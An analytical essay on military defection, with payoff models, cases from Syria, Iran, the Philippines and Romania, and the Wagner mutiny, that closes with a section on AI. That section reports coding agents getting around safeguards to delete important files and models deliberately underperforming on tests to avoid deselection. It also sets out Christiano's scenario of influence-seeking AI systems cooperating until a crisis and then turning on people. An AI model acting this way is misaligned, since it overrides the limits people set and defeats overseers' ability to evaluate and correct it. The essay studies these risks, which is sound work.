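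The evidence on **force structure** is harder to judge. *Arab armies* (Gaub 2014) classes both armies as tied to a particular regime, but describes Syria's as cohesive and Libya's as not. This fairly describes what happened, but it is close to circular as an explanation because the study measures weak cohesion by desertion and disintegration. Both rulers had built a loyal core that fought for them. The clearest difference is that Asad kept control of the rest of his army, while Gaddafi lost control of the rest of his in the east within days. With only two countries, which also differed in size, terrain and foreign support, nobody can say how much of this difference came from how each ruler had organised his forces.

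### Encouraging soldiers to go home

Based on their interviews, Ohl and colleagues advised Western governments to encourage desertion without helping rebels recruit, for example by improving conditions for Syrian refugees so that deserters did not need a militia's pay. In the example of the 100 brigades, this would mean persuading soldiers to go home rather than join the opposition.

The proposal might well have saved lives, but Gaub's argument suggests a drawback. If the soldiers most reluctant to shoot leave first, the ruler keeps the most willing. How much this helps him depends on how many soldiers he needs. In July 2014 Gaub thought Syria's remaining army seemed capable of crushing the rebels. A year later Asad was offering deserters an amnesty, and in September 2015 Russia sent its air force to rescue him.

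## What early and late defectors gain and lose

Riad al-Asaad, the colonel who announced the Free Syrian Army in July 2011, lost a leg in a bombing and waited more than 13 years for Bashar al-Asad to fall, while an officer who deserted in the first week of December 2024 waited only a few days. Opposition movements often promise extra rewards to people who join early, but those rewards have to be worth the added risk.

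### Moving now or waiting

Let q be the chance that the regime falls. An officer who defects now gets B1 if it falls and loses c if it survives. If he waits until he can see who is winning, he gets B2 after a fall, and nothing changes for him if the regime survives. Moving now is worth qB1 − (1 − q)c and waiting is worth qB2, so he gains by moving now only if

q > c / (B1 − B2 + c).

Suppose an insider who defects early loses 8 if the ruler survives (c = 8) and gains 4 if the ruler falls (B1 = 4). If the opposition treats latecomers almost as well as early defectors, so that a late defector gains 2 (B2 = 2), he should defect early only if he puts the chance of a fall above 80 percent. If the opposition punishes latecomers, so that a late defector loses 6 (B2 = −6), a chance above 44 percent is enough.

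This resembles the coordination game described earlier, except that here an officer who stays loyal at first can still change sides later, though he may leave it too late. Suppose latecomers get 2 if they cross in time, while those still at their posts when the regime falls lose 10. An officer with an even chance of crossing in time should expect −4 from waiting if the regime falls, and his threshold for defecting drops from 80 to 50 percent. Waiting is therefore dangerous in a regime that might collapse within days, as Syria's did.

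The calculation also treats q, the regime's chance of falling, as fixed. This assumption fits a captain better than a general, whose defection can make the regime more likely to fall. Suppose B2 is 2 and the regime has a 40 percent chance of falling if a general waits but a 75 percent chance if he defects. Defecting is then worth 1 to him and waiting 0.8, so he should defect, even though neither chance reaches 80 percent.

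### Mercy for latecomers

On the last day of a war, an officer who is certain that his side has lost can only surrender or keep fighting, since it is too late to defect early. If he expects a payoff of -10 either way, he has little reason to hand over the airport he is guarding. An amnesty that raises the payoff from surrendering to 2 gives him a good reason to do so.

The same amnesty can do harm if officers expect it a year in advance. An officer who thinks the regime has a 60 percent chance of falling would defect at once if late defectors faced a payoff of −6, but would wait if they could expect 2. If enough officers wait, the regime may survive.

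An opposition can avoid some of this conflict by rewarding early defectors more instead of punishing late ones, because only the gap between B1 and B2 affects the officer's timing. With B2 at 2, raising B1 from 4 to 12 lowers the threshold to 44 percent again. But a movement in exile has few good jobs to offer, and it can threaten punishment without using any resources until it wins.

The opposition could set a deadline for the amnesty. But once its forces reach the capital, it gains by forgiving whoever still holds the airport, even if the deadline has passed. Officers who foresee this will ignore the deadline.

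### Promises after victory

Promises of safety have a similar weakness. The opposition needs an officer's help before the regime falls, but afterwards it may gain more by putting him on trial. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which someone has good reason to make a promise now but little reason to keep it later. Suppose an early defector has been offered 4 but sees an even chance that the new government will prosecute him anyway, leaving him with −10 instead. His expected payoff if the regime falls, B1, drops to −3. Even if latecomers face −6, the regime must now have a 73 percent chance of falling for early defection to be worthwhile to him, up from 44 percent.

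People who promise defectors safety may lack the power to keep that promise. After the shah's commanders declared neutrality on 11 February 1979, Iran's provisional prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, objected to summary trials but could not stop the revolutionary courts. Attackers shot and killed the commander of the ground forces, Abdolali Badrei, on the day of the declaration. Firing squads executed the air force commander, Amir Hossein Rabii, and the head of the secret police, Nasser Moghaddam, that April. The chief of staff, Abbas Gharabaghi, hid and later reached France, and the navy commander, Kamal Habibollahi, also escaped abroad. Hossein Fardoust, a general and childhood friend of the shah, stayed in Iran and died in detention in 1987.

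Rank and past service probably mattered more in these men's deaths than the date they defected, since thousands of junior officers had served the shah until the same day without facing a firing squad. Early disloyalty did not guarantee safety either. The new government's first chief of staff was Mohammad-Vali Gharani, a general whom the shah had imprisoned after an alleged coup plot in 1958. He left the post within weeks, and assassins from a small Islamist group killed him in April 1979.

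Laws can make a promise more credible, at least for a time. In *The Fate of Former Authoritarian Elites Under Democracy*, Albertus (2019) followed the top members of outgoing authoritarian regimes across Latin America from 1900 to 2015. Where a regime left behind a constitution that survived the change to democracy, its former elites were more likely to regain political or economic power and less likely to face punishment. Albertus found the same pattern using statistical methods designed to address the possibility that a regime strong enough to impose a lasting constitution might have protected its members without one. Legal protection can still be withdrawn, as in Argentina, where Congress limited prosecutions of officers in 1986 and 1987 but annulled those laws in 2003, and many trials followed.

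Armed men may prefer to protect themselves. *Syria's new rulers are working to unify military power*, in New Lines Magazine, quotes a commander in the Syrian National Army (SNA), a Turkish-backed rebel alliance, who said he would join the new defence ministry but never give up his weapon. "My rifle is my only guarantee of safety," he said. A government that lets such men keep their forces makes its promise of safety more believable, but also leaves them able to fight the government.

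### Same week, different fates

Fidel Ramos and Juan Ponce Enrile both broke with Ferdinand Marcos in February 1986, three days before the Philippine president fled, but Ramos gained more by defecting. He had led the Philippine Constabulary, a national police force, under Marcos's martial law. The new president, Corazon Aquino, made him chief of staff of the armed forces and later defence secretary, and he won the presidency himself in 1992. Enrile stayed on as defence minister until November 1986, when Aquino dismissed him amid reports of a coup plot. He later had a long career in the Senate.

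Timing cannot explain why Ramos and Enrile fared differently. What they did after defecting probably mattered more. Ramos defended Aquino against several attempted coups, while Enrile became her rival almost at once.

In Libya, Mustafa Abdul Jalil and Abdul Fatah Younis left Gaddafi's government within about a day of each other. Abdul Jalil led the rebels' council until August 2012, when he handed power to an elected congress. Younis became the rebels' military commander. In July 2011, the month before Tripoli fell, the council summoned him from the front for questioning, and men from his own side killed him.

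The rebels trusted Abdul Jalil more than Younis, perhaps partly because of their pasts. Younis had served Gaddafi for four decades, while Abdul Jalil had publicly criticised the government for holding prisoners whom courts had acquitted. Who ordered Younis's death and why remains disputed. The formula does not account for his case because it assumes that an early defector is in danger only if the regime survives.

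Victor Stănculescu's reward for defecting changed over time. He was a deputy defence minister in Romania in December 1989 and one of the generals sent to Timişoara, where troops shot protesters. Ceauşescu put him in charge of the defence ministry on 22 December, after the minister died. Stănculescu ordered the troops back to barracks, urged Ceauşescu to leave by helicopter, and then helped organise Ceauşescu's trial.

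General Victor Stănculescu changed sides in the last hours of Nicolae Ceaușescu's rule in December 1989, and by February 1990 he was Romania's defence minister. But in 1999 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for the killings in Timişoara, and the conviction became final in 2008 after a long series of appeals. His late defection would have looked successful in 1995, but by 2010 he was in prison. If he had defected earlier, he might not have taken part in the repression for which the court punished him.

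### Syria's early defectors

Hussein Harmoush and his family suffered heavily for his early defection. In June 2011 he became the first Syrian officer to oppose the crackdown publicly, according to AFP's *Regime executes Free Syrian Army colonel*. The regime then destroyed his family's houses, arrested his brothers and killed several relatives, according to Syrian Future Movement's *The Honored Number (15) Presented to Hussein Harmoush*. Enab Baladi's *Turkish officer accused of delivering Hussein Harmoush to Assad regime arrested* (2026) reports that kidnappers seized him in Turkey on 29 August, about two months after he arrived, and handed him over to Asad's government.

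A human rights group soon reported that air force intelligence had shot the officer, but AFP could not confirm it. In February 2025 his son said witnesses had told him that his father died in Saydnaya prison on 19 January 2012. The punishment reached the officer even though he had already escaped abroad, and it also harmed people who had not defected. An officer with a large family in a town the regime controls has more to lose than a single man from the same unit.

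Defectors who survived had to wait for Asad's fall to be rewarded, and even then the rewards were uneven. In December 2024 the new authorities named 49 people as officers of the future army, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. The New Arab counted only three defectors from the old army on the list, alongside foreign fighters and commanders from Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the group that had led the offensive. Some senior defectors had expected to be at the centre of the new force.

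By November 2025 Syria's defence ministry had interviewed over 3,100 defected officers and returned more than 2,000 to service, according to The New Arab's *Syria restores defected Assad-era officers amid effort to rebuild army* (2025). The state news agency SANA reported in April 2026 that 4,193 defected non-commissioned officers had applied to return. The ministry had reinstated 1,406, suspended 669 applications that did not meet its conditions, and was still processing the rest.

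Defecting early did not guarantee a soldier priority for posts in Syria's post-conflict defense sector. ALMustafa (2026), in *The Logic of Appointments in Syria's Post-Conflict Defense Sector*, finds that the government gave broader opportunities first to defectors who had been active in armed factions and only then to those living abroad. A sergeant who deserted in 2012 and spent the war working in Lebanon could therefore rank behind someone who deserted later and fought in a faction. This makes sense for a government that wants experienced and trusted soldiers, but it gives future deserters less reason to stay out of the fighting.

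Senior defectors have also received titles that may carry little power. In March 2026 Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported that the ministry had formed an advisory committee whose authority was unclear. Its members include Riad al-Asaad and Mohammed al-Haj Ali, who headed the National Defence College until he defected in August 2012. ALMustafa thinks defectors' appointments may have limited effect because one network dominates supply and operational decisions. His database of appointments shows men from HTS leading the defence ministry, the general staff and intelligence.

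A few early defectors got commands in Syria's new army. Ahmad Binian al-Hariri left the old army in 2011 and led the Daraa Division in 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Profiles of commanders in the new Syrian army’s regional divisions* (2025). Sayf Boulad, another early defector, led the 76th Division until the government removed him and two other former SNA commanders in August 2026, as Bigot (2026) reported in *Syria removes three civil war-era commanders in army shake-up*. He resigned rather than accept an administrative job, according to L'Orient Today's *In Syria, the purge of three former warlords illustrates Damascus’s tightening control*. Despite his early defection, the government seems to have removed Boulad because it distrusted a former militia leader whose old troops had joined the army largely intact.

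Some who stayed with Asad have suffered severely for it. A Syrian court sentenced him and several officials to death in August 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria arrests Assad-era officer convicted in Austria*, and the authorities announced 26 arrests of old-regime figures between 1 and 28 September, according to SANA. But Asad's army still had at least 60,000 troops in November 2024, so most men who served to the end probably did not go to prison. Those who stayed also faced dangers besides arrest, as the killings of Alawites in March 2025 showed.

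### How little the larger studies show

Famous defectors give a misleading picture of how early defection usually turns out. Suppose 100 officers in different countries defect early and 25 of their regimes fall. If each officer gains B1 = 4 when the regime falls and loses c = 8 when it survives, the 100 officers lose an average of 5 each. But if five of the successful ones become ministers or presidents, most readers will hear about those five and very little about the 75 whose regimes survived. The benefits of waiting are also easy to miss, because officers who change sides at the last moment and keep their jobs get little attention.

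A good test would follow every officer in several armies, record who defected and when, and compare the defectors' later lives with those of officers of the same rank who stayed. Existing research falls far short of this. Albertus examines the upper ranks of old regimes without separating early defectors from late ones. Baturo observes in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* that researchers lack systematic knowledge even of what former leaders do after leaving office. *Choosing Sides*, the 2026 study of veterans mentioned earlier, addresses the question more directly.

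Evidence on the punishment c has a different gap. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga 2013) studies when dictators remove powerful rivals to prevent a coup. Such a purge shows whom a ruler fears, but not what happens to people who rebel and fail.

Purges after a failed coup can also punish those who waited. After Turkey's failed coup in July 2016, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, most of whom cannot have taken part in the fighting. If officers who wait expect to lose 4 whenever a revolt fails, the threshold in the first example falls from 80 to 67 percent. A ruler who punishes almost everyone may therefore frighten his officers but also give them less reason to stay out of the next revolt.

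### The regimes that follow

Defectors who help to win a revolution can later threaten the government it produces. In *The Dark Side of Defection*, Ashley (2026) compares nonviolent revolutions worldwide from 1945 to 2013 in which security forces defected with those in which they did not. Defection was associated with more coups and civil wars afterwards and with less democratic regimes. Ashley argues that defectors have distinctive motives and opportunities to destabilise a new democracy, as well as the weapons to do it.

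The Philippines after Marcos fits this argument well. Gregorio Honasan, a colonel among the officers whose plot set off the 1986 revolt, led a coup attempt against Aquino in 1987. In Libya and Syria, the damage began before the old regimes fell. Chenoweth's essay for openDemocracy describes how defectors took their weapons with them, regrouped as armed challengers and largely displaced the nonviolent movements.

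*The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* reaches a similar conclusion from 36 successful revolts since 1945. It compares the level of democracy five and ten years after each revolt with how broadly civilians took part and what the military did. New regimes were more likely to be democratic where the military had been least involved in toppling the old one. The study describes its measures as crude, and it must share many cases with Ashley's, so it does not independently confirm Ashley's findings.

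Both studies examine revolutions that succeeded, which could make defection look more harmful than it is. Suppose 20 countries have weak dictators who fall without any defection, and four of these countries later suffer coups. Another 20 have strong dictators who fall only because soldiers defect, and ten of these countries later suffer coups. The coup rate is 20 percent without defection and 50 percent with it. But if the soldiers in the second group had stayed loyal, their dictators would have remained in power.

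This also helps reconcile Ashley's finding with Croissant and colleagues' result that most loyalty shifts led to democracy. Croissant and colleagues compare loyalty shifts with repression and coups, while Ashley compares revolutions with one another and considers later instability. A country can become a democracy within three years of its army changing sides and still have a coup in the fifth year.

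New governments may be fragile for reasons that have little to do with defectors. In Stanford FSI's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, Clarke traces this fragility to how nonviolent movements win. They can topple a ruler by bringing many different groups into the streets, but they come to power without reliable security forces or a disciplined party. When the new leaders send the crowds home, they lose their main leverage over the old elite, and the coalition starts to split.

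Egypt fits both explanations. The army removed Mubarak in 2011 and Morsi in 2013, as Ashley would expect. But by the second removal, the coalition of 2011 had broken apart and many of its members had turned against Morsi, which fits Clarke's explanation. Researchers could distinguish between the two by recording who carries out later coups. Officers who defected should be prominent among the plotters if Ashley is right, whereas Clarke would expect officers who stayed loyal to be just as likely to plot.

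*Stumbling out of the Gates* argues that when parts of the old security forces defect and survive into the new state, the government concentrates on protecting itself from coups and leaves itself more exposed to insurgents and foreign enemies. Defectors have a commitment problem as well as the new rulers, because an officer who has abandoned one ruler cannot easily prove that he will stay with the next. A government that doubts him may replace him, as Aquino did with Enrile, and officers in other countries who hear of it have one more reason to wait before defecting.

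## Neither joining nor resisting: the Wagner mutiny of June 2023

An officer who waits to see who is winning may never have to choose a side. On 24 June 2023 an armed column drove towards Moscow for most of the day, and most of the soldiers and officials who could have helped or stopped it did neither.

Passivity here means neither defending the ruler nor joining his challenger. Unlike a shirker, a passive officer may have received no order. Loyal commanders without orders stay in barracks, as do commanders who don't understand what is happening and those who privately hope the ruler will fall.

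Suppose an officer puts the challenger's chance of winning at 5 percent in one case and 60 percent in another. If he fights for the ruler, he loses 3 points for the danger whatever happens. He also gains 1 point if the ruler survives and loses 10 if the ruler falls. If he joins the challenger, he gains 4 points if the ruler falls and loses 8 if the ruler survives. If he does nothing, he loses nothing if the ruler falls. If the ruler survives, he loses 1 point if nobody had told him to act, but 8 if he ignored a direct order.

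| Challenger's chance of winning | Fights for the ruler | Does nothing | Joins the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, no order | −2.55 | −0.95 | −7.4 |
| 60%, no order | −8.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 5%, direct order | −2.55 | −7.6 | −7.4 |
| 60%, direct order | −8.6 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

If he has no order to act, his best choice is to wait, whether he expects the challenger to win or lose. If he has been ordered to act, he should fight for the ruler when he thinks the challenger has a 5 percent chance of winning, and join the challenger when he thinks the chance is 60 percent. We therefore can't infer much about his expectations or sympathies from his inactivity unless we know that he was ordered to act, and in Russia in 2023 we often don't know this.

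### From Rostov towards Moscow

Wagner was a private military company under Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who grew rich on state catering contracts. It did much of Russia's fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. Prigozhin spent months publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from Wagner. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry announced that all volunteer formations must sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused the next day, and on 13 June President Vladimir Putin publicly backed the ministry.

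Signing would have ended Prigozhin's independent command. Meduza's *Just the beginning of the end of the beginning* (2023) concludes that Prigozhin's real aim in the mutiny was to improve his bargaining position. He said he was responding to a missile strike on a Wagner camp, but Meduza found several signs that his video of the damage was fake. The times below come from Pir-Budagyan's *Prigozhin’s Mutiny by the Hour* (2023).

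| Moscow time | Wagner | The state |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June, 9:25 p.m. | Prigozhin says his commanders will punish those responsible for Russian deaths | The ministry denies shelling Wagner (9:48) |
| 24 June, 2:03 a.m. | He says his men have entered Russia | Two generals appeal to the fighters to stop (2:13) |
| 5:15 a.m. | Images show fighters around the Southern Military District headquarters in Rostov-on-Don | |
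| 10:00 a.m. | | Putin calls the revolt a betrayal and promises punishment |
| 11:48 a.m. | | Ramzan Kadyrov, head of Chechnya, says his units are on their way |
| 2:36 p.m. | Reports place the column around Yelets and Yefremov, some 360 km from Moscow | The foreign intelligence chief condemns the revolt (2:40) |
| 7:25 p.m. | Prigozhin says his columns are turning back | President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus announces a deal (8:07) |

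Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men. British intelligence reportedly put the whole force at about 8,000, and estimates of the column heading for Moscow range from 4,000 to 5,000. The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin* says only a minority of some 20,000 Wagner fighters followed him, which fits the British figure. Many of them had not known about the plan beforehand and did not know which side to take, so some fighters inside Wagner were passive too.

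The usual statement that the column stopped 200 km from Moscow also comes from Prigozhin. Some reports placed Wagner men much closer, at Kashira or Kolomna, but the nearest position analysts could confirm from images was about 330 km from the city.

The state resisted in places. Aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot down an Il-22 command plane and between one and six helicopters, killing at least 13 servicemen. Officials in Lipetsk region had excavators dig up the highway, and troops prepared defences along the Oka river, south of the capital. But no ground force stopped the column before Prigozhin halted it himself.

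According to Lukashenko, Putin had decided to destroy Wagner, but Lukashenko persuaded him to wait. Lukashenko then told Prigozhin by phone that nobody would hand over Shoigu or Gerasimov. Prigozhin eventually dropped his demand for the two men and agreed to move to Belarus in return for guarantees of safety. This account flatters Lukashenko, but the terms he described match those the Kremlin announced.

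### What commanders and officials did

General Sergei Surovikin, who commanded the aerospace forces and was deputy commander of the war in Ukraine, was one of the two generals who appealed to Wagner at 2:13 a.m. He told the fighters to stop and obey the president, and some viewers thought he looked like a hostage. He had been the main link between Prigozhin and the high command, and American officials later told the New York Times that he had known about the plan in advance. If so, he may have hoped it would succeed and lost his nerve, or he may have opposed it all along without reporting it. People familiar with the matter told the journalist Alexei Venediktov that Surovikin knew but was not among the plotters.

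The other general was Vladimir Alekseyev, deputy head of military intelligence, who called the revolt a stab in the back. A few hours later he and a deputy defence minister were sitting with Prigozhin in the captured headquarters in Rostov. In a video republished by Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian opposition site, Prigozhin says he wants Gerasimov and Shoigu, and Alekseyev answers with a smile, "Take them." He may have meant it, or he may have been humouring an armed man whom he was trying to talk into leaving.

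Regional governors began declaring support for Putin on Saturday morning, after Moscow told them to, according to The Moscow Times' *Wagner Mutiny Stirs Panic, Uncertainty and Hope for Change*. Janes (2023), a defence intelligence company, thinks a senior Kremlin official, Sergei Kiriyenko, probably coordinated the statements. The statements are therefore poor evidence of what the governors wanted. Two exceptions stand out. Rustam Minnikhanov, the head of Tatarstan, issued a brief statement that never appeared on his own website or social media. A separate Janes assessment notes that Aleksey Dyumin, governor of Tula, which lay on Wagner's route, made no public statement for either side and did not declare an emergency.

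Even Kadyrov waited until Putin had spoken, more than 14 hours after Prigozhin's announcement. *Akhmat to the rescue* (Aleksandrov, 2023) reports that his Akhmat force was the only military unit in Russia that declared itself ready to put down the revolt. The Chechens set off for Rostov but never reached the city centre. One of their commanders later said some teams had come within 500 to 700 metres of Wagner's men.

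The best evidence on civilian officials comes from ECFR's *Fighting spirit*, for which a researcher interviewed 12 senior people in ministries and federal agencies shortly after the mutiny and again in early July. Those in the economy and digitalisation ministries said their ministers had told staff to decide for themselves what to do. Ten of the 12 were outside Moscow when the mutiny ended. Some of them had fled, but it was a Saturday in June, so others may have been away for the weekend. Unlike the governors, appointed ministers mostly avoided taking a position. The digitalisation minister, for example, advised Russians to contact their loved ones.

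### Hedging, hopelessness or a slow state

Some of this looks like hedging. A governor who issues a statement but keeps it off his own website has obeyed Moscow, but will have a little less to explain if the government there changes. Pro-war bloggers, who had more freedom than officials, offer a rough comparison. DFRLab's *How Russian pro-war Telegram channels addressed the Wagner mutiny* (2023) examined 20 influential channels and found that seven wavered over whom to support or how to respond, while the rest held the same position throughout.

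Another explanation, that insiders thought the mutiny was hopeless, explains well why no large unit joined but poorly why officials stayed silent. Prigozhin had a few thousand men on the road, offered no alternative government and said he was not trying to overthrow Putin. Western officials thought he would have lost decisively in Moscow. But an official who is sure the president will win can back him at almost no risk. The officials in the ECFR interviews also feared reprisals from Wagner if it succeeded, so they did not think success was impossible.

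The Russian state responded slowly. The Polish research institute OSW (2023) attributes the security bodies' inaction partly to a lack of orders and partly to their belief that the Kremlin controlled Wagner. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Putin issued no orders for most of the day, though they had a clear interest in making him look weak. CIA director William Burns said Russia's security services and decision-makers had appeared adrift. Lukashenko admitted that he and Putin "got the situation wrong".

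Surprise alone cannot explain why Russia's leaders were slow to respond. Viktor Zolotov, the head of the National Guard, said the authorities had learned from leaks that a rebellion would begin between 22 and 25 June. Western officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Federal Security Service (FSB) had discovered the plot two days before its planned start, which forced Prigozhin to move early. But a garrison commander near Voronezh might not have heard any of this, and he had good reason to wait for orders, since an officer who moves tanks without them during a revolt may look like a rebel. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (2023), from the Finnish research institute FIIA, argues that cautious subordinates and scattered armed groups had helped Putin stay in power, but became weaknesses once one of those groups marched on the capital.

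Until Putin's speech at 10 a.m., a commander in Rostov could reasonably have believed that he was watching a quarrel between two men who both served Putin. Inaction after the speech is more revealing, but the column turned back less than nine and a half hours later, and some forces did act in that time. Missing orders probably explain most of what the army units along the road did. Hedging explains the behaviour of at least a few politicians, but the evidence that combat officers were hedging is weak.

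### How much hidden disloyalty was there?

Prigozhin claimed on the morning of 24 June that half the army was ready to join him. An American defence official later said that large numbers of soldiers had left their commanders for Wagner, but nobody has published evidence of this. Prigozhin mentioned two regular soldiers who had died on his side. The Loop reports that no army or security unit defected as a whole, despite sympathy with his grievances, and Emily Ferris told the BBC much the same in RUSI's *Russia leadership rallies behind Putin after Wagner mutiny* (2023).

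The mutiny is good evidence that sympathy for a rebel, even a popular one, does not quickly turn into defection. It is not good evidence that the army was loyal to Putin, because an officer who hated the war or wanted Shoigu gone might still have seen no reason to follow Prigozhin. Only 22 hours passed between Prigozhin's announcement and his retreat, so officers had little time to find out what their colleagues would do. The column also turned back before it met the troops preparing to block it on the Oka. We would know much more if those troops had received a direct order to fire and had either obeyed or refused.

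The fighters in the column may themselves have been unwilling to overthrow the government. Igor Yeliseyev, a lawyer who worked for Prigozhin from 2016, told Fontanka (2026) that Wagner's commanders understood the aim of punishing the army's leaders but would not have supported a seizure of power. He has reasons to say this even if it is not true. The march's aim partly determines whether it was legally a mutiny, and calling it an attempt to overthrow the president would be dangerous in Russia.

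### The war as a weakness and as a restraint

The war had made Putin more vulnerable to a revolt. It had given Prigozhin tanks, air defences, thousands of experienced men and a reputation as a hero. It had also drawn most of the army into Ukraine or close to it, leaving few ground troops along the road to Moscow.

But the war also gave soldiers a reason not to fight one another. Surovikin warned Wagner that the enemy was waiting for Russia's internal situation to get worse, and a Ukrainian deputy defence minister did call the crisis a window of opportunity. Putin compared the revolt to the events of 1917, when Russia was also at war. An officer who accepted these warnings had reason not to join Wagner, but also not to attack it, since a battle between Russians would have helped Ukraine whoever won. The war may therefore have encouraged passivity more than either loyalty or revolt.

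Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, said afterwards that Wagner's departure had made no noticeable difference at the front. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Russians' support for peace talks had risen eight percentage points in a month, to 53 percent, in a poll by the independent Levada Center. Levada's director, Denis Volkov, thought people feared that the mutiny could lead to bigger setbacks in Ukraine.

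### What Russians told pollsters

In Levada's polls, the share of respondents who completely or partially approved of Prigozhin fell from 58 percent on 22–23 June, just before the mutiny, to 29 percent on 25–28 June, just after it, according to Meduza's *Poll reveals Prigozhin's approval rating slashed in half in aftermath of insurrection* (2023). Re: Russia (2023) reported a similar fall in Russian Field's telephone polls, from 55 percent in mid-June to 29 percent at the end of the month. Approval of Putin did not change, while support for Shoigu fell, according to the Levada Center (2023).

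Two pollsters found almost the same drop within days of the mutiny, so we can be fairly confident that the mutiny changed people's answers, but less confident that it changed their opinions. Putin had gone on television to call the revolt a betrayal, which made it more dangerous to express approval of its leader. At least 70 percent of the people Russian Field phoned refused to take part. In a Levada telephone survey of 1,006 people between 28 June and 1 July, about a fifth still supported Prigozhin, and more than 30 percent were undecided or preferred not to say. Re: Russia suggests that his potential support could therefore have been significant.

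The Levada Center reported that 65 percent of respondents in the same survey judged Wagner's part in the war positively. This result is consistent with a fear of praising Prigozhin. Two days before the survey began, Putin had called most Wagner fighters patriots misled by their commanders, so respondents could safely praise the group but not Prigozhin.

General measures of mood moved much less. Russia.Post reports that people's assessments of their own well-being in June were unchanged from May, although they had fallen sharply after the partial mobilisation of autumn 2022. In The Moscow Times' *Russians Appeared to Welcome Wagner Rebels With Open Arms*, Volkov described the public's attitude to Prigozhin as "a passive approval — the position of observers". He said the same of attitudes to Putin, since nobody had taken to the streets to support the authorities either.

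The Russia Program's *Spinning Prigozhin* found, however, that state television's claims of public support for Putin increased through 24 June and peaked that evening. According to the study, these claims were probably meant to stop undecided people from siding with the mutineers. That would make sense if viewers were basing their choices on what they expected others to do.

The officials ECFR interviewed also changed their account within weeks. In the first days they said the regime was badly exposed, and one called the mutiny a stress test that the regime had passed "by sheer luck". By early July most said Putin had come out of it well. ECFR concludes that the mutiny strengthened their loyalty. That may be right, since they had seen how much they could lose under Prigozhin. But the sample was only 12 people, and officials who had decided that Putin would stay had good reason to sound loyal,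 even in a confidential interview.

### Punishment, rewards and later revelations

The FSB dropped its case against the mutineers on 27 June, and two days later Putin met Prigozhin and Wagner's commanders at the Kremlin. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, Prigozhin's private jet crashed north-west of Moscow, killing all ten people on board, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. FIIA attributes the crash to an explosion. Western officials blamed the Kremlin, which denied responsibility. OSW argues that Putin's guarantees are now worthless, so the next rebels are unlikely to negotiate with him. Rebels who share this view have less reason to halt an advance on Moscow, as Wagner did 200 km from the city.

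The state broke up Wagner over the following months. By mid-July the defence ministry said it had received more than 2,000 pieces of military hardware from the group. The Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026) reports that Wagner's men went to the ministry, the National Guard, Kadyrov's Akhmat and Redut, another mercenary company. In Africa, a force under the defence ministry and military intelligence took over most of Wagner's operations. Babel (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Prigozhin's son Pavel still has about 500 men in the Central African Republic, a tenth of the number his father had across the continent.

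Putin kept Russia's armed men under separate commands after the mutiny. He promised the National Guard heavy weapons, and a new law let governors form their own military units. The Moscow Times (2023) called this a fragmentation of the security services that would increase rivalry between them. *The Continued Myth of Russia's Imminent Collapse* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) pointed out that Putin was still firmly in power, contrary to many predictions in 2023, and that his security and intelligence services had grown stronger.

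In September 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, who headed Ukrainian military intelligence in 2023, confirmed that he had been in regular contact with Prigozhin until shortly before the mutiny, according to *Kirill Budanov a comunicat cu Evgheni Prigojin înainte de revolta Wagner* (Dima, 2026). He did not say what they had discussed, so his statement does not establish that Ukraine knew about the revolt or encouraged it.

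The Kremlin also had to work out who had been disloyal and who had merely been slow or confused. According to press reports in July, the authorities had detained at least 13 senior officers for questioning and suspended or dismissed about 15. Surovikin was among those detained and lost his command in August, although he had publicly called on Wagner to stop less than five hours after Prigozhin's announcement. An acquaintance of Prigozhin told the Financial Times that Surovikin had tried to talk Prigozhin out of the mutiny. Dyumin, the governor who said nothing, became an aide to Putin in May 2024. Putin may well have known things about both men that outsiders do not.

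## Would AI systems inside institutions wait for a crisis?

A commander who does nothing during a revolt may be loyal, confused or waiting to see who wins. Some writers on AI expect the same uncertainty about AI systems once governments, companies and armies depend on them. In the best-known version of this worry, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI systems might cooperate with people for years and then stop, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

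### Christiano's argument

Machine learning tries out huge numbers of variations on a system and keeps whatever scores well on a training objective. Christiano worries that some of the resulting systems would tend to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training would not weed them out, because performing well is a good way for them to gain influence. At first they would provide useful services and look harmless. Some systems would fail conspicuously, but if people handled the small failures well, they might never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

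Christiano expected institutions to automate so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A system that seeks influence could then gain more from its position after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. He expected such systems to stop cooperating during a crisis because that would be the first moment when recovery was impossible. The shock would also set off the failures. A few systems would go wrong, the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those in their training, and frightened people would make matters worse.

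The argument has four premises. Some of the systems in use must seek influence, behaving well must serve their interests while people can still recover, a crisis must make recovery impossible, and enough systems must turn against people or fail at about the same time. Human insiders have often found acting together the hardest part.

### Evidence that such systems exist

Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many goals would make influence useful, while developers intend only a narrow range of goals. But developers improve their systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

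The evidence has grown since then. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) found some capacity for scheming in most leading models, but reported actual deception only in simulated settings. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which defines scheming as covert misalignment, describes cases from real use. For example, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files and deleted important ones. The paper also cites research in which some models did worse on tests when a high score would have made developers less likely to select them. That behaviour is closer to what Christiano described, because it depended on what would happen to the models afterwards, but doing worse on a test is still far from cooperating for years.

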